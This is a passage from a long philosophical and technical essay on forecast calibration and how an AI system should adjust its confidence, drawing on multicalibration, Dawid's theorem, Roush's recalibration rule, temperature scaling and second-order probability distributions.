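This is the reference class problem, which Hájek raised about his chance of living to 80. Calibration can't resolve it, because all four forecasters are calibrated.

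A defender of single credences can reasonably reply that the four numbers are conditional probabilities given different information, so they don't compete. Someone who knows that the question is short and about law should use both facts and state 0.6. The forecaster who does so also has the lowest Brier score. Using everything one knows works well in this table, but a real question has many more features, such as its language, its date and the court involved, and each one that the model takes into account leaves fewer past cases to count. The overall rate of 70 in 100 has a 95% confidence interval from about 60% to 78%, while the interval for 15 in 25 is about 41% to 77%. If the model uses every feature, it is left with a class that contains only the question itself and has no track record. A Bayesian avoids the empty class by starting from a prior, but then has to choose the prior, which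 is similar to choosing a class.

Sometimes the relevant cell is missing from the data. Suppose someone knows the table's totals and that each cell holds 25 questions, but not how many answers in each cell were right. If x short law answers were right, then 40 − x short history answers were right. That can't exceed 25, so x is at least 15. Likewise, 5 + x long history answers were right, so x is at most 20. The success rate on short law questions is therefore between 60% and 80%, so the overall law rate of 50% can't be used as the estimate. The totals give no reason to prefer one number in that range over another, so a reasoner has to add an assumption to pick one, for example about how subject and length combine.

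Published success rates often have this form. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's AI agents complete research tasks without help. The rate in October was 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours. For different types of task, it was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives rates for broader categories from the same research: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis, and 43% for building research infrastructure.

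An agent about to spend the equivalent of three hours on code for running models could cite a rate of 46% based on the task's length or 25% based on its type, and perhaps 43% if the task counts as infrastructure. These rates can't be combined into a rate for three-hour tasks of that type without further data. They also cover different periods, with the rates by type covering 1 August to 18 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

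### Calibration in many classes at once

One response is to demand more than calibration overall. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires a forecaster to be calibrated within every class on a chosen list. For each class S and each stated confidence c,

P(right | the question is in S, confidence = c) = c.

If the list of groups contains history, law, short and long questions, three of the four forecasters fail. The one that always states 0.7 is wrong about law questions, because the model gets 50% of them right. The one that goes by length states 0.8 for short law questions, but the model gets 60% of them right. The one that goes by subject states 0.9 for short history questions, which the model always gets right. Only the forecaster that uses both subject and length passes, so multicalibration gives 0.6 for a short law question.

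That success depends on the list and on what else the forecasters can see. Suppose one forecaster also distinguishes contract law from tax law. Of the 25 short law questions, 15 are about contracts, with 12 answered correctly, and 10 are about tax, with 3 answered correctly, so this forecaster states 0.8 for contract questions and 0.3 for tax questions. A second forecaster instead checks whether the question names a court case. Of the same 25 questions, 10 name a case, with 9 answered correctly, and 15 don't, with 6 answered correctly, so the second forecaster states 0.9 and 0.4. Both forecasters are still calibrated within history, law, short and long questions, but for a short tax question that names a case, the first states 0.3 and the second states 0.9.

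*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) explains why disagreement between calibrated forecasters can't be ruled out in advance. A forecaster calibrated on every possible class, including classes with a single member, would have to state the true probability of each case. But nobody could check that without seeing many copies of every case. With a realistic amount of data, several forecasters can pass the same tests and disagree widely about individual cases.

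### Reconciling rival forecasts

Roth and colleagues also show that such a disagreement can be largely resolved. If two forecasters disagree substantially about many cases, those cases include a large group on which at least one forecaster is wrong on average, and ordinary data are enough to tell which. The procedure collects the cases where one forecaster's number is higher than the other's by more than some tolerance ε, and separately those where it is lower by more than ε. It measures the success rate in each group, corrects the forecaster with the larger error there, and repeats until few disagreements remain.

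For example, the forecasters that go by subject and by length differ by more than a tolerance of 0.2 on two groups of questions. On long history questions they give 0.9 and 0.6, and the actual rate is 0.8. On short law questions they give 0.5 and 0.8, and the actual rate is 0.6. The forecaster that goes by length has the larger error in both groups, so the procedure corrects it twice.

| | By subject | By length, before | By length, after | Actual rate |
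| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short history | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Long history | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Short law | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Long law | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The two corrections lower that forecaster's Brier score from 0.20 to 0.18. In general, if the forecasters disagree by more than ε on a share α of the cases, one correction lowers one forecaster's Brier score by at least αε²/8. A Brier score can't fall below zero, so the process must end. It doesn't need much more data than estimating the average in a single class of size α.

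This is a strong argument against the view that equally good models could disagree about most cases indefinitely. It also weakens one argument for intervals, because a range that comes only from rival models should shrink as those models learn from each other.

The procedure guarantees that the two forecasts will roughly agree, but both can still be wrong. On long law questions, the two forecasters end at 0.5 and 0.6, while the actual rate is 0.4. A smaller tolerance would keep the process going but require more data. The true rate can lie outside the range between two reconciled forecasts, so that range is not a safe interval.

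Roth and colleagues give a deeper reason why data can't settle individual probabilities. It could be that it rains each day with probability ½, or that God chose half the days at random in advance and made rain certain on those. Records of rain would look the same in both cases. If someone forecast the rain correctly day after day, everyone would have to give up the ½, but until then the data give no reason to reject it.

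The guarantee also leaves out a small share of cases. Roth and colleagues imagine a man, Kasey, in the 1% on whom the reconciled models still disagree. They can't tell him which number is right. Because there are so few people like him, they suggest that a panel of experts could look at his case, or that he could get the benefit of the doubt. For an AI system, this would mean giving one number for most answers and a warning or a range for the rest.

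### What a coherent forecaster believes about its own calibration

In a 1982 paper, Dawid asked what a forecaster should believe about its own calibration. His forecaster is coherent, meaning that its probabilities obey the laws of probability. Each day it forecasts the next day's weather, and it learns the result before it forecasts again. Dawid proved that such a forecaster must give probability 1 to being calibrated in the long run.

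The reason is fairly simple. The forecast is the forecaster's own expectation of the outcome, given everything it knows that day. By its own lights, then, the difference between outcome and forecast has an expected value of zero every day, whatever came before. Such differences can't keep adding up in one direction, and their average tends to zero. The argument works for the days with a forecast near 30%, for Mondays, or for days after rain. It works for any endless selection of days, provided that someone can decide whether to include a day before seeing its weather. (Otherwise one could select only the dry days.)

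So a coherent forecaster is certain that it will be calibrated in every reference class it could recognise in advance. Dawid thought this result destructive for the theory of coherence, because no sensible forecaster is that sure of its own calibration. He imagines a forecaster who names a temperature each day and gives a 50% chance that the next day's maximum will exceed it. After many days, the maximum has exceeded the named temperature 80% of the time. The forecaster sees these results as independent tosses of a fair coin that happened to land heads too often, so they give no reason to expect anything but 50% from now on.

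Defenders of coherence can say that this forecaster started with too narrow a view. If it had allowed for the possibility that its temperatures were too low, it would have raised them long before the record reached 80%. Dawid himself shows that, under mild conditions, a forecaster becomes calibrated if it spreads its initial belief over a family of models that includes the true one. But it is hard to know whether the family is wide enough. Dawid's example is a forecaster that treats rainy days like tosses of a coin with unknown bias. After r rainy days out of n, it gives rain a probability of (r + 1)/(n + 2). If it rains on 30% of days in the long run, the forecast settles at 30%, and the forecaster is calibrated overall. But if rainy days come in clusters, rain might follow rain 60% of the time, and the forecaster will still state 30% on those days, a mismatch it was certain from the start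 would not happen.

*The calibration question* is more forgiving. It lets a forecaster attribute some bad results to luck, provided the forecaster weighs that explanation against a sense of how little it knows. This is sensible advice, but Dawid's forecaster can't take its own ignorance into account in this way.

The theorem doesn't apply to a language model that answers a batch of questions and gets the results only at the end. Such a model could coherently suspect that it is overconfident across the whole batch. The results would be new information that it could use when answering the next batch.

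### Calibration without knowledge

David Oakes proved in 1985 that no fixed method of forecasting is calibrated on every sequence of events, even though Dawid's forecaster is certain that it will be calibrated. A simple version of the argument uses an opponent who knows the method and so can work out each forecast in advance. The opponent makes the event happen whenever the forecast is below 50% and prevents it otherwise. Events forecast below 50% then always happen and the others never do, so every forecast is at least 50 points off. A user who searches for questions that a model gets wrong with high confidence acts roughly like this opponent.

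Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra found a way around the problem in 1998 by having the forecaster pick some forecasts at random. The opponent may know the method and all past forecasts, but must fix the outcome before seeing the random choice. Under that condition, the forecaster can guarantee long-run calibration whatever the opponent does.

One way to do this starts from a grid of possible forecasts, 0%, 1% and so on up to 100%, and a record of how often the event happened after each. A forecast of 0% can't have been too high, and a forecast of 100% can't have been too low. So either some forecast on the grid has an accurate record, or there are two neighbouring forecasts of which the lower has been too low and the higher too high. In the second case, the forecaster picks one of the two at random. If the event happens, picking the higher forecast improves its record, while picking the lower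 one worsens its record. If the event doesn't happen, the effects are reversed. With the right odds of picking each, the expected harm to the records is close to zero either way.

This forecaster needs no knowledge of the weather or anything else it forecasts. Good calibration is therefore poor evidence that a forecaster knows its subject, and a better test wouldn't fully solve the problem. In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni proved that if a test is guaranteed to pass an expert who knows the true probabilities, an ignorant forecaster can pass it too. In 2008, however, Al-Najjar and Weinstein, and separately Feinberg and Stewart, showed that some tests can tell an informed forecaster from an uninformed one if both forecast the same events. Similarly, the differences between the four forecasters above showed only when someone compared their Brier scores or their results on particular classes.

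Even so, calibration is useful to a person who acts on the forecasts. Foster and Hart prove that it is equivalent to having no regret, meaning that users who choose the best action for each stated probability could not have done better by consistently responding to the same numbers in some other way. Suppose that relying on a right answer gains one point and relying on a wrong answer loses two, so that relying gains points on average when the probability of being right is above two thirds. With 0.7 for every answer, a user relies on all 100 and scores 70 − 60 = 10 points. With the rates by subject, a user relies only on the history answers and scores 45 − 10 = 35. Neither user has any regret in this sense, although the second scores more than three times as many points. For the short law question, a user would rely on the answer if given 0.7 or 0.8, but not if given 0.5 or 0.6.

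### From test to deployment

All these measurements use past cases, but people want to know about future ones. Distribution shift is a change in the kind of data a system receives, for example between testing and use. Rudner and Toner give the example of a self-driving car trained in San Francisco and then used in Boston, where it encounters snow.

A change in the mix of cases can be enough to make a calibrated forecaster miscalibrated. Suppose the model with the four success rates is used at a law firm, where 80% of the questions are about law and half the questions in each subject are short. Its success rate on each kind of question stays the same, but its overall rate falls from 70% to 58%. The forecaster that always gives 0.7 is now overconfident by 12 points, and so is the one that uses only length. The forecasters that use subject, or both subject and length, remain perfectly calibrated.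 This is another argument for narrow classes, since they protect against changes in the mix of the features they take into account.

They don't help if the cases within a class change, for instance if the firm's short law questions are about statutes passed after the model's training. Rudner and Toner describe a medical classifier that works in one hospital and may fail in another because the equipment is different. They point out that a model calibrated in the laboratory is not guaranteed to stay calibrated on meaningfully different data, and that it is often impossible to know in advance which differences will matter. Conformal prediction, which attaches ranges to predictions, also assumes that new cases resemble old ones. Li and colleagues saw the problem on a small scale when they trained language models to state calibrated confidence, and the models' calibration improved much less on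 unfamiliar kinds of questions.

The shift from benchmarks to real work appears to be large. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) give several reasons in *We tried to automate Epoch*, including that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade and that developers sometimes train models with particular benchmarks in mind. They tested AI systems on tasks that staff at their research group, Epoch AI, do regularly, and the best systems scored 65% on average.

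Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates of the length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time. The length was about 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after Naam adjusted for flawed tasks and tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmark scores were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because benchmark times assume a generally skilled programmer, and an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. Even so, anyone who expected 80% success at work on tasks as long as the benchmarks suggest would have been badly overconfident.

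Shifts also happen after deployment, since people change what they ask a system to do as they learn what it can do. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October. The company cautions, EconoTimes reports, that researchers may have assigned different tasks by then, so the figures don't isolate the change in ability. Either way, an agent that still used its March success rate in October would have stated half the correct probability. A larger sample in March would not have prevented this error, because it would only have narrowed the interval around 23%.

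## Adjusting confidence for one's own track record

If a model is right only 75% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, the obvious remedy is to replace the 90% with 75%. An engineer can do this from outside without philosophical difficulty, but a reasoner correcting itself runs into a puzzle, because if its credences obey the laws of probability and it knows what they are, it can't also believe that they are unreliable.

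### Why a coherent reasoner can't think itself unreliable

The philosopher Roy Sorensen calls a person an anti-expert about a claim p if either they believe p and it is false, or they don't believe p and it is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* gives his argument that nobody who is consistent and knows their own beliefs can believe they are an anti-expert about p. If a person knows they believe p, then believing they are an anti-expert would commit them to p being false, which contradicts their belief. If they know they don't believe p, it would commit them to p being true, which they don't believe.

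A much milder self-criticism fails in the same way. Let q be an answer and P(q) the reasoner's credence in it. Call the reasoner confidently wrong if P(q) is above 0.99 and q is false, or P(q) is below 0.01 and q is true. Suppose P(q) is in fact above 0.99 and the reasoner is certain of that. It must then give the second possibility probability 0, and the first is exactly as probable as q being false. So

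P(confidently wrong) = P(not q) = 1 − P(q) < 0.01,

and the reasoner can't give more than 0.05 to being confidently wrong. Slightly imperfect self-knowledge doesn't help. To get above 0.05, the reasoner would have to give a probability of more than 0.04 to its credence being below 0.01, when it is really above 0.99.

The same holds for a class of answers. If a model assigns a credence of 0.99 to each of 100 answers, the expected number of errors is one. The model can assign some probability to there being ten errors, but no more than 0.1, because a higher probability would raise the expected number above one. If its record shows ten errors per hundred at this confidence, it can't accept that error rate for these answers and keep a credence of 0.99 in each.

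Sometimes no credence is stable. A forecaster might know that it faces the opponent in David Oakes's argument, who always acts against the forecast. If its credence is 40%, it can infer that the event will happen, but if it then raises its credence to 100%, it can infer that the event won't.

Raleigh, in *A New Anti-Expertise Dilemma*, compares two responses to such cases. Earl Conee thinks a person should suspend judgement, even though they can see that doing so makes the claim true. Sorensen finds that too lax and thinks a rational person would refuse to believe they were in such a case, however strong the evidence. Raleigh's own example is the thought "I am not in my present overall state of mind." A thinker can work out by reflection alone that this thought creates the problem, so there is no evidence for Sorensen's rational person to reject.

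In *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, Egan and Elga (2005) distinguish evidence that a faculty is unreliable, meaning that it doesn't track the truth well, from evidence that it is anti-reliable, meaning that it tends to give wrong answers. Most bad track records are less extreme than anti-reliability. Egan and Elga think a person who gets evidence of anti-expertise should stay coherent and change the opinion in question. The evidence shows that the person has been an anti-expert, but once they have absorbed it, they no longer are one.

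Sherrilyn Roush, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, objects that a defect in one's past self gives one's present self no reason to change anything. She also thinks that Egan and Elga skip the hard step, which is explaining why the man in their example, whose memory is failing, should lower his credence that a student is called Sarah from 0.99 to 0.90. They start their calculation after that drop, and find that hearing someone call her Kate should then shake his belief more than it would have at 0.99.

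The first objection seems too strong. If someone learns that a belief they formed a minute ago came from an unreliable method, they have a reason to change it now. The second objection is harder to answer, because a reasoner correcting itself needs to know how large the correction should be.

### Two rules and two doctors

Sliwa and Horowitz, in *Respecting All The Evidence*, compare two answers using a story about an anaesthetist called Anton, who has to choose between dose A and dose B. The medical evidence, read correctly, settles that B is right, and that is what Anton concludes. Then the hospital chef tells him that his breakfast contained mushrooms that impair reasoning, so that doctors in his condition choose the right dose only 60% of the time. The chef is mistaken and the mushrooms were harmless, but neither man knows this. A colleague, Ana, reads the same evidence badly, concludes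 that the dose is A, and gets the same warning.

Roger White discussed the first rule in *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers* (2009), without fully endorsing it. People trust a thermometer only as far as they think it reliable, and White asks whether they should treat their own judgements the same way. Under the rule, which Sliwa and Horowitz call guess calibration, a person who concludes q should have a credence in q equal to their prior expected reliability about q. This is an average over the levels of reliability they think possible, estimated without relying on the reasoning under suspicion.

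The second condition prevents a reasoner from using confidence in its own answers as evidence of a good track record. Some philosophers think that Anton should stay confident in B while doubting that his evidence supports it. Sliwa and Horowitz point out that if he did this with patient after patient, he would be confident of every dose, count every dose as right, infer that he had an excellent record and conclude that the mushrooms had no effect on him, all without checking a single case. Similarly, a language model that marks its own answers by repeating the reasoning behind them would get an excellent record, but that record would be worthless as evidence of its accuracy.

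The rule also has to use the system's reliability for the specific conclusion it reached. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* cites Yoaav Isaacs on the need to take base rates into account. Suppose 1% of patients have a disease, and a system correctly diagnoses 90% of those who have it and 90% of those who don't. Out of 1,000 patients, it will diagnose the disease in 9 who have it and 99 who don't. Its positive diagnoses are right only about 8% of the time, so a credence of 0.9 in one of them would be far too high.

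Under guess calibration, Anton should be 60% confident of B and Ana 60% confident of A. Sliwa and Horowitz object that this makes Ana as rational as Anton, although she misread the evidence and he didn't. David Christensen reasonably answers this sort of complaint by saying that someone who responds properly to one piece of evidence after mishandling the rest is still less rational than someone who got every step right.

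Sliwa and Horowitz prefer a rule they call evidential calibration, which says that when the evidence favours q over not-q, one's credence in q should equal the expected reliability of one's educated guess that q. The evidence favours B, so both doctors should be 60% confident of B, and only Anton has responded correctly.

Roush objects that Ana can't follow this rule. She can't tell from the warning that she has read the evidence the wrong way round, and if she could tell that the evidence favoured B, she wouldn't have concluded A. The difficulty also shows up in the scores. Suppose 100 doctors really have eaten such mushrooms and 60 of them choose the right dose.

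| Rule | Anton's credence in B | Ana's credence in B | Share of claims given 0.6 that are true | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guess calibration | 0.6 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.24 |
| Evidential calibration | 0.6 | 0.6 | 100% | 0.16 |

Guess calibration makes the doctors calibrated. Evidential calibration would give them a better Brier score, because every doctor would favor the right dose, but they would be underconfident by 40 points, and the improvement would depend on information that 40 of them don't have. Evidential calibration may therefore be a fair standard for grading the doctors if the grader already knows what the evidence supports, but a fallible system can't follow it as a procedure.

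It also has two odd consequences. First, it ignores how strongly the evidence favours B, so Anton ends at 0.6 whether the evidence alone would justify 0.7 or 0.99. Sliwa and Horowitz reply that strong evidence shouldn't always protect a belief, because a drugged mathematician should doubt even a proof, which gives the strongest support there is. Second, Anton's credence in B differs from his own estimate of the rational credence. He considers it 60% likely that the evidence favours B, which would make the rational credence 0.6, and 40% likely that it favours A, which would make it 0.4. His estimate is therefore 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, but he is supposed to stay at 0.6. Sliwa and Horowitz accept that such mismatches can be rational.

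### Roush's rule

Both of these rules use a single figure for reliability, however sure the person was. Roush, in *Second Guessing* (2009), uses the whole calibration curve instead. She writes it as an objective conditional probability,

PR(q | P(q) = x) = y,

which means that the objective probability of q, given that the reasoner has credence x in it, is y. The observed share of right answers at each confidence is evidence about this curve, as is anything else that bears on reliability, such as a lack of sleep.

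In one of her examples, a witness to a murder is 95% sure that John did it, and then learns that confident eyewitnesses tend to be overconfident. Suppose the research puts them at 70%. The witness now has two pieces of information:

P(q) = 0.95 and PR(q | P(q) = 0.95) = 0.7.

Together they seem to imply that the objective probability of q is 0.7. The Principal Principle, extended from chances to other objective probabilities, then gives a credence of 0.7. In general,

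P(q | P(q) = x and PR(q | P(q) = x) = y) = y.

Roush calls this condition Cal. A reasoner who follows standard Bayesian updating, adopting the credence it already had conditional on what it has just learned, will move its credence from x to y. Cal takes precedence over Synchronic Reflection when there is information about reliability. Synchronic Reflection is the principle that one's credence in q, given that this credence is now x, should be x.

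In *Bayesian Re-Calibration*, Roush (2017) herself points out a gap in one step of this derivation. The two pieces of information don't strictly imply that the objective probability of q is 0.7, unless it was also objectively very probable that the witness would be 95% sure. She closes the gap with a conditional version of the Principal Principle, under which one's credence in q should be y, given that B is true and that the objective probability of q given B is y. Cal follows immediately if B is the statement that one's credence in q is x.

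If the 60% in the doctors' story holds at every level of confidence, Roush's rule agrees with guess calibration. But if doctors who felt certain were right 70% of the time and those who merely leaned one way were right 55% of the time, Anton and Ana would need to check their own confidence, which Ana can do as easily as Anton. The rule can also raise a credence if the record shows underconfidence, or even reverse one. If a system is right only 20% of the time when it answers yes-or-no questions with 90% confidence, it should be 80% confident of the opposite answer.

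Roush thinks her approach also removes the original puzzle. The laws of probability constrain P, but they don't determine how P must relate to PR. She therefore holds that a reasoner can coherently be 95% sure of q and highly confident that q's objective probability is 0.7, provided the reasoner isn't completely certain of its own credences. Such a reasoner violates only the Principal Principle, and the rule corrects that violation.

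Suppose the witness accepts Cal and is 99% sure of both pieces of information. Then P(q) can be at most 0.99 × 0.7 + 0.01 = 0.703, so it can't be 0.95. If a witness who is just as sure of the information does have P(q) = 0.95, their credence in q given both pieces must also be about 0.95, which violates Cal, and updating on the information will barely change P(q).

The rule does work when the research comes as news. Beforehand, the witness might have thought it 10% likely that people this sure are right 70% of the time, and 90% likely that they are right about 98% of the time, which averages out at 0.95. On learning that the 70% is correct, the witness moves to 0.7. More generally, a reasoner who accepts Cal and knows that its credence is x must satisfy

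x = Σ P(the curve gives y at x) × y.

An AI system can be unsure how reliable it is, but it must expect to be calibrated on average until it learns otherwise. This is close to what Egan and Elga recommend. A reasoner that comes to think its credence is too high must lower it. Roush adds the size of the correction, which Egan and Elga leave out.

### Temperature scaling

Engineers make similar corrections routinely. In temperature scaling, they take the score z that a model computes for each possible answer and divide it by a number τ before turning the scores into probabilities:

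p_k = exp(z_k / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j / τ).

The same formula controls randomness when a model picks its words, but here it adjusts only the reported confidence. With two options, setting τ = 2 takes the square root of the odds, so 90% confidence (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 75% (3 to 1), and 99% becomes about 91%. *SupportCal* (2026) explains that dividing every score by the same positive number keeps the scores in the same order, so the model's answer stays the same.

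The engineer chooses τ using questions that have known answers and are not in the final test. For example, Kumaran and colleagues chose the value that gave the lowest expected calibration error on 1,000 factual questions they had set aside.

*Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) applies temperature scaling to a Llama model alongside three alternatives, including isotonic regression, a more flexible method that can fit any curve that never falls. But Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, found that a single fitted temperature worked better on question answering than more elaborate corrections to the token probabilities.

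*From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) tested language models on whether one thing directly causes another. Raising the temperature improved the calibration of a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model, which had been overconfident, but didn't correct its wrong answers. On a yes-or-no question, an answer with a probability above 50% stays above 50% at any temperature. Scaling by a single temperature therefore can't produce the reversal that Roush's rule would require for a system that is right 20% of the time.

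In an extreme case, *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) adapted the method to confidences that a model states in words and fitted it on medical exam questions. The best temperature was about 47.9, which squeezed stated confidences between 50% and 100% into the range from 50% to 62%. Guess calibration has a similar effect on the doctors, who all end at 60% however sure they were. The correction kept the answers in the same order of confidence, so it didn't help identify which ones to withhold.

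### When the system has to correct itself

The engineer's credences are separate from the model's, and no law of probability requires them to agree. An engineer can be certain that the model's 90% should be read as 75%, and can apply that correction repeatedly without changing the model. Roush thinks that people should treat their own judgements as they would treat anyone else's. But a reasoner's first judgement and its correction belong to one set of credences, which has to be coherent as a whole.

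When a system learns from its track record, that record therefore describes an earlier version of the system. Suppose an engineer has fitted τ = 2 to a model whose 90% answers are right 75% of the time, and further training then teaches the model to state 75% for such answers itself. If left in place, the engineer's correction lowers the 75% to 63%, which is too low. Anyone who trains a model on its own results has to measure the calibration curve again. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) describes a way to adjust the model and the correction together instead of fitting a fixed correction afterwards.

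A self-correcting system might also seem to need one correction after another. For example, a model might be right 80% of the time when it states 90% confidence, and 70% of the time when it states 80%. If it lowers an answer from 90% to 80% to match its record, perhaps it should then lower the answer to 70% for the same reason, and continue from there.

Roush replies that the 70% comes from the wrong group. It describes answers that started at 80%, while this one started at 90% and was corrected to 80%. Answers with that history are right 80% of the time, so no further correction is needed. A second correction would need separate evidence, for instance that answers corrected from 90% to 80% have lately been right only 75% of the time. Each further correction needs a record of a narrower class of answers, and Roush suspects that people usually run out of evidence after the first. A system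 with a large log of graded answers might have enough evidence for more corrections, though a new version of the model would need a new log.

This reply assumes that the system can read its record correctly. If the mushrooms also impaired Anton's ability to judge how reliable he was, he would have to discount his estimate of 60%, then his estimate of how much to discount it, and so on. Sliwa and Horowitz have no solution, and think there may be no fact about what he should believe. A separate program that fits τ doesn't share the model's faults, which is a good practical reason to have it make the correction.

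### A curve known only roughly

So far the reasoner has known what its record implies. In her 2017 paper, Roush extends the rule to cases where it doesn't. A pilot calculates that she has enough fuel to fly 50 miles further than planned, and is 99% sure of it. Then she notices that she is at 10,500 feet, where a lack of oxygen can impair reasoning without the sufferer noticing. Suppose it affects half of all people at that height. If r is the probability that her original credence x was reliable, and m is the credence she should have if it wasn't, her new credence is

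r × x + (1 − r) × m.

Roush sets m at 0.5 because, if the pilot's credence was off, nothing indicates in which direction or how far. The pilot's adjusted credence is then 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.745. With a 70% chance of impairment, it would be about 0.65. A pilot who had started at 0.7 would fall only to 0.6, and one who had started at 0.5 would stay there.

A 50% chance of being impaired differs from a 50% chance of being right. In the version of the story in the encyclopedia's entry on higher-order evidence, the pilot knows that people making such calculations at her altitude reach the correct conclusion only half the time, so guess calibration would put her confidence in her conclusion at 0.5.

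The result depends heavily on Roush's value of 0.5 for m, which she gets by treating every objective probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely if the pilot is impaired. If the pilot refused to average over possibilities she knows nothing about, m could be anything from 0 to 1, and her credence could be anything from 0.495 to 0.995. A second pilot might know from thousands of test flights that impaired pilots are right exactly half the time, and would reach the same 0.745 that the first pilot gets by averaging. A study of impaired pilots could change the first pilot's 0.745 a lot, but would hardly change the second pilot's.

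## Uncertainty about an error rate expressed as a probability distribution

Defenders of single probabilities would let both pilots state 0.745, even though the two have different evidence. They hold that a reasoner who doesn't know an error rate can still have a precise probability of error by averaging over the rates it considers possible.

### The averaging argument

Suppose a system thinks it equally likely that it gets 10% of chemistry questions wrong and that it gets 30% wrong. Its probability that the next chemistry answer is wrong is then

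0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.2.

If any rate r from 0 to 1 is possible, the sum becomes an integral:

P(next answer wrong) = ∫ r f(r) dr,

where f is a second-order distribution, meaning a probability distribution over the possible error rates. The integral is the mean of f. The argument needs only the laws of probability and the rule that someone who knew the rate would adopt it as their credence. Anyone with a second-order distribution therefore already has a single probability for the next error. They can still say that the rate is somewhere between 10% and 30%, but that is a statement about the rate. If they care only about expected winnings, a ticket that pays £1 if the next answer is wrong is worth exactly 20p to them.

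### What the mean leaves out

Statisticians often describe uncertainty about a rate with a Beta distribution, Beta(a, b), whose mean is a/(a + b). Each error adds one to a and each right answer adds one to b. Beta(1,1) treats every error rate as equally likely. Someone who starts there and marks 98 answers, 49 of them wrong, gets Beta(50,50), which puts about 95% of its probability on rates between 0.4 and 0.6.

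The table compares the two distributions, assuming that errors are independent once the rate is fixed.

| Event | Beta(1,1) | Beta(50,50) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The next answer is wrong | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The next two are both wrong | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| The next ten are all wrong | 0.09 | 0.0015 |
| The next is wrong, after five errors in five trials | 0.86 | 0.52 |

If the distribution over the error rate r has mean m and variance σ², the probability of two errors is the mean of r², which equals m² + σ². This is 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3 for Beta(1,1) and about 1/4 + 0.0025 = 0.2525 for Beta(50,50). After five errors in a row, the distributions become Beta(6,1) and Beta(55,50), with means of 6/7 (about 0.86) and 55/105 (about 0.52).

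Beta(1,1) and Beta(50,50) both give a probability of 0.50 that the next answer is wrong. That number is enough for a single bet on the next answer, but not for an engineer whose safeguard fails only if ten answers are all wrong. Raising 0.5 to the tenth power gives about 1 in 1,000, which is roughly right under Beta(50,50). Under Beta(1,1) the probability is 1 in 11, because each error is evidence of a high error rate and so makes further errors more likely. The 0.50 also doesn't determine how much the system should revise its estimate after its next few results.

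The problem is reporting only "50%". Precise credences are not at fault, since every entry in the table is a precise probability.

### Reporting resilience

One remedy is to report the number's resilience, a notion the philosopher Brian Skyrms discussed in 1977. The system would state its estimate and how far it expects new evidence to move it. Marking 100 more answers would change the 50% by about 29 percentage points (one standard deviation) with Beta(1,1), and by about 3.5 points with Beta(50,50). Some human forecasters similarly say how much another few hours of research might change their estimate.

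A report of an estimate's resilience has to name the kind of evidence, because an estimate can be resilient to one kind and not to another. Marking other answers would barely move the Beta(50,50) estimate, but checking the answer in question would move the probability that it is wrong to 0 or 1.

### Carr's argument against imprecise credences

Critics of precise probabilities object that evidence is often too poor to support any particular second-order distribution. James Joyce gives the example of a coin of unknown bias. Someone who treats every bias as equally likely must assign a probability of exactly 17/101 to getting fewer than 17 heads in 100 tosses, which is 1/606 more than the probability of rolling a one with a fair die. Joyce doubts that someone who knows nothing about the coin could justifiably call it a mistake to bet on the die instead.

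In *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, Carr (2019) replies that a person can have this credence and still doubt that the evidence justifies it. They would then also doubt that betting on the die is a mistake. More generally, she thinks that unclear evidence calls for uncertainty about what to believe, and that this uncertainty can consist of precise credences.

Carr's main argument uses an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, in which a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. No number stands out as the right degree of confidence that the next object will be toothpaste, so a believer in imprecise credences might answer with a range, such as 0.2 to 0.8. Carr asks why the range should stop at 0.8 rather than 0.80001, since evidence too vague to pick out one number is also too vague to pick out two endpoints.

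Carr's opponents could allow many ranges, but then they have no clear reason to forbid many single numbers. They could require the full range from 0 to 1 whenever the objective chances are unknown, but that would leave people with almost no opinions. Or they could blur the endpoints by giving probabilities near the middle of the range more weight than those near the edges. Carr thinks this is their best option, but a weight on a probability then looks just like a credence that the evidence supports that probability. The weights form a precise distribution, and the weighted average of the probabilities gives a number to bet with.

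This is a strong argument against ranges with sharp edges. It is weaker against someone who can explain the weights as something other than credences, and Carr doesn't claim to have ruled out such an explanation.

She also denies that having a precise credence means claiming knowledge one lacks. Someone with a credence of 0.5 in heads can have no idea what the coin's bias is and doubt that it is fair. And if the evidence leaves it indeterminate which credence is rational, it doesn't follow that the credence should be indeterminate. Suppose someone promises a lecturer £100 for wearing neon yellow trousers, and the lecturer wears a borderline shade. It may be indeterminate whether the £100 is owed, but the promise doesn't require an indeterminate payment.

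Carr deliberately doesn't say which credence the onlooker should have, because she argues that unclear evidence leaves this uncertain. She therefore gives no guidance to an engineer who has to choose a number to build into a system.

### Why single outcomes reveal only the mean

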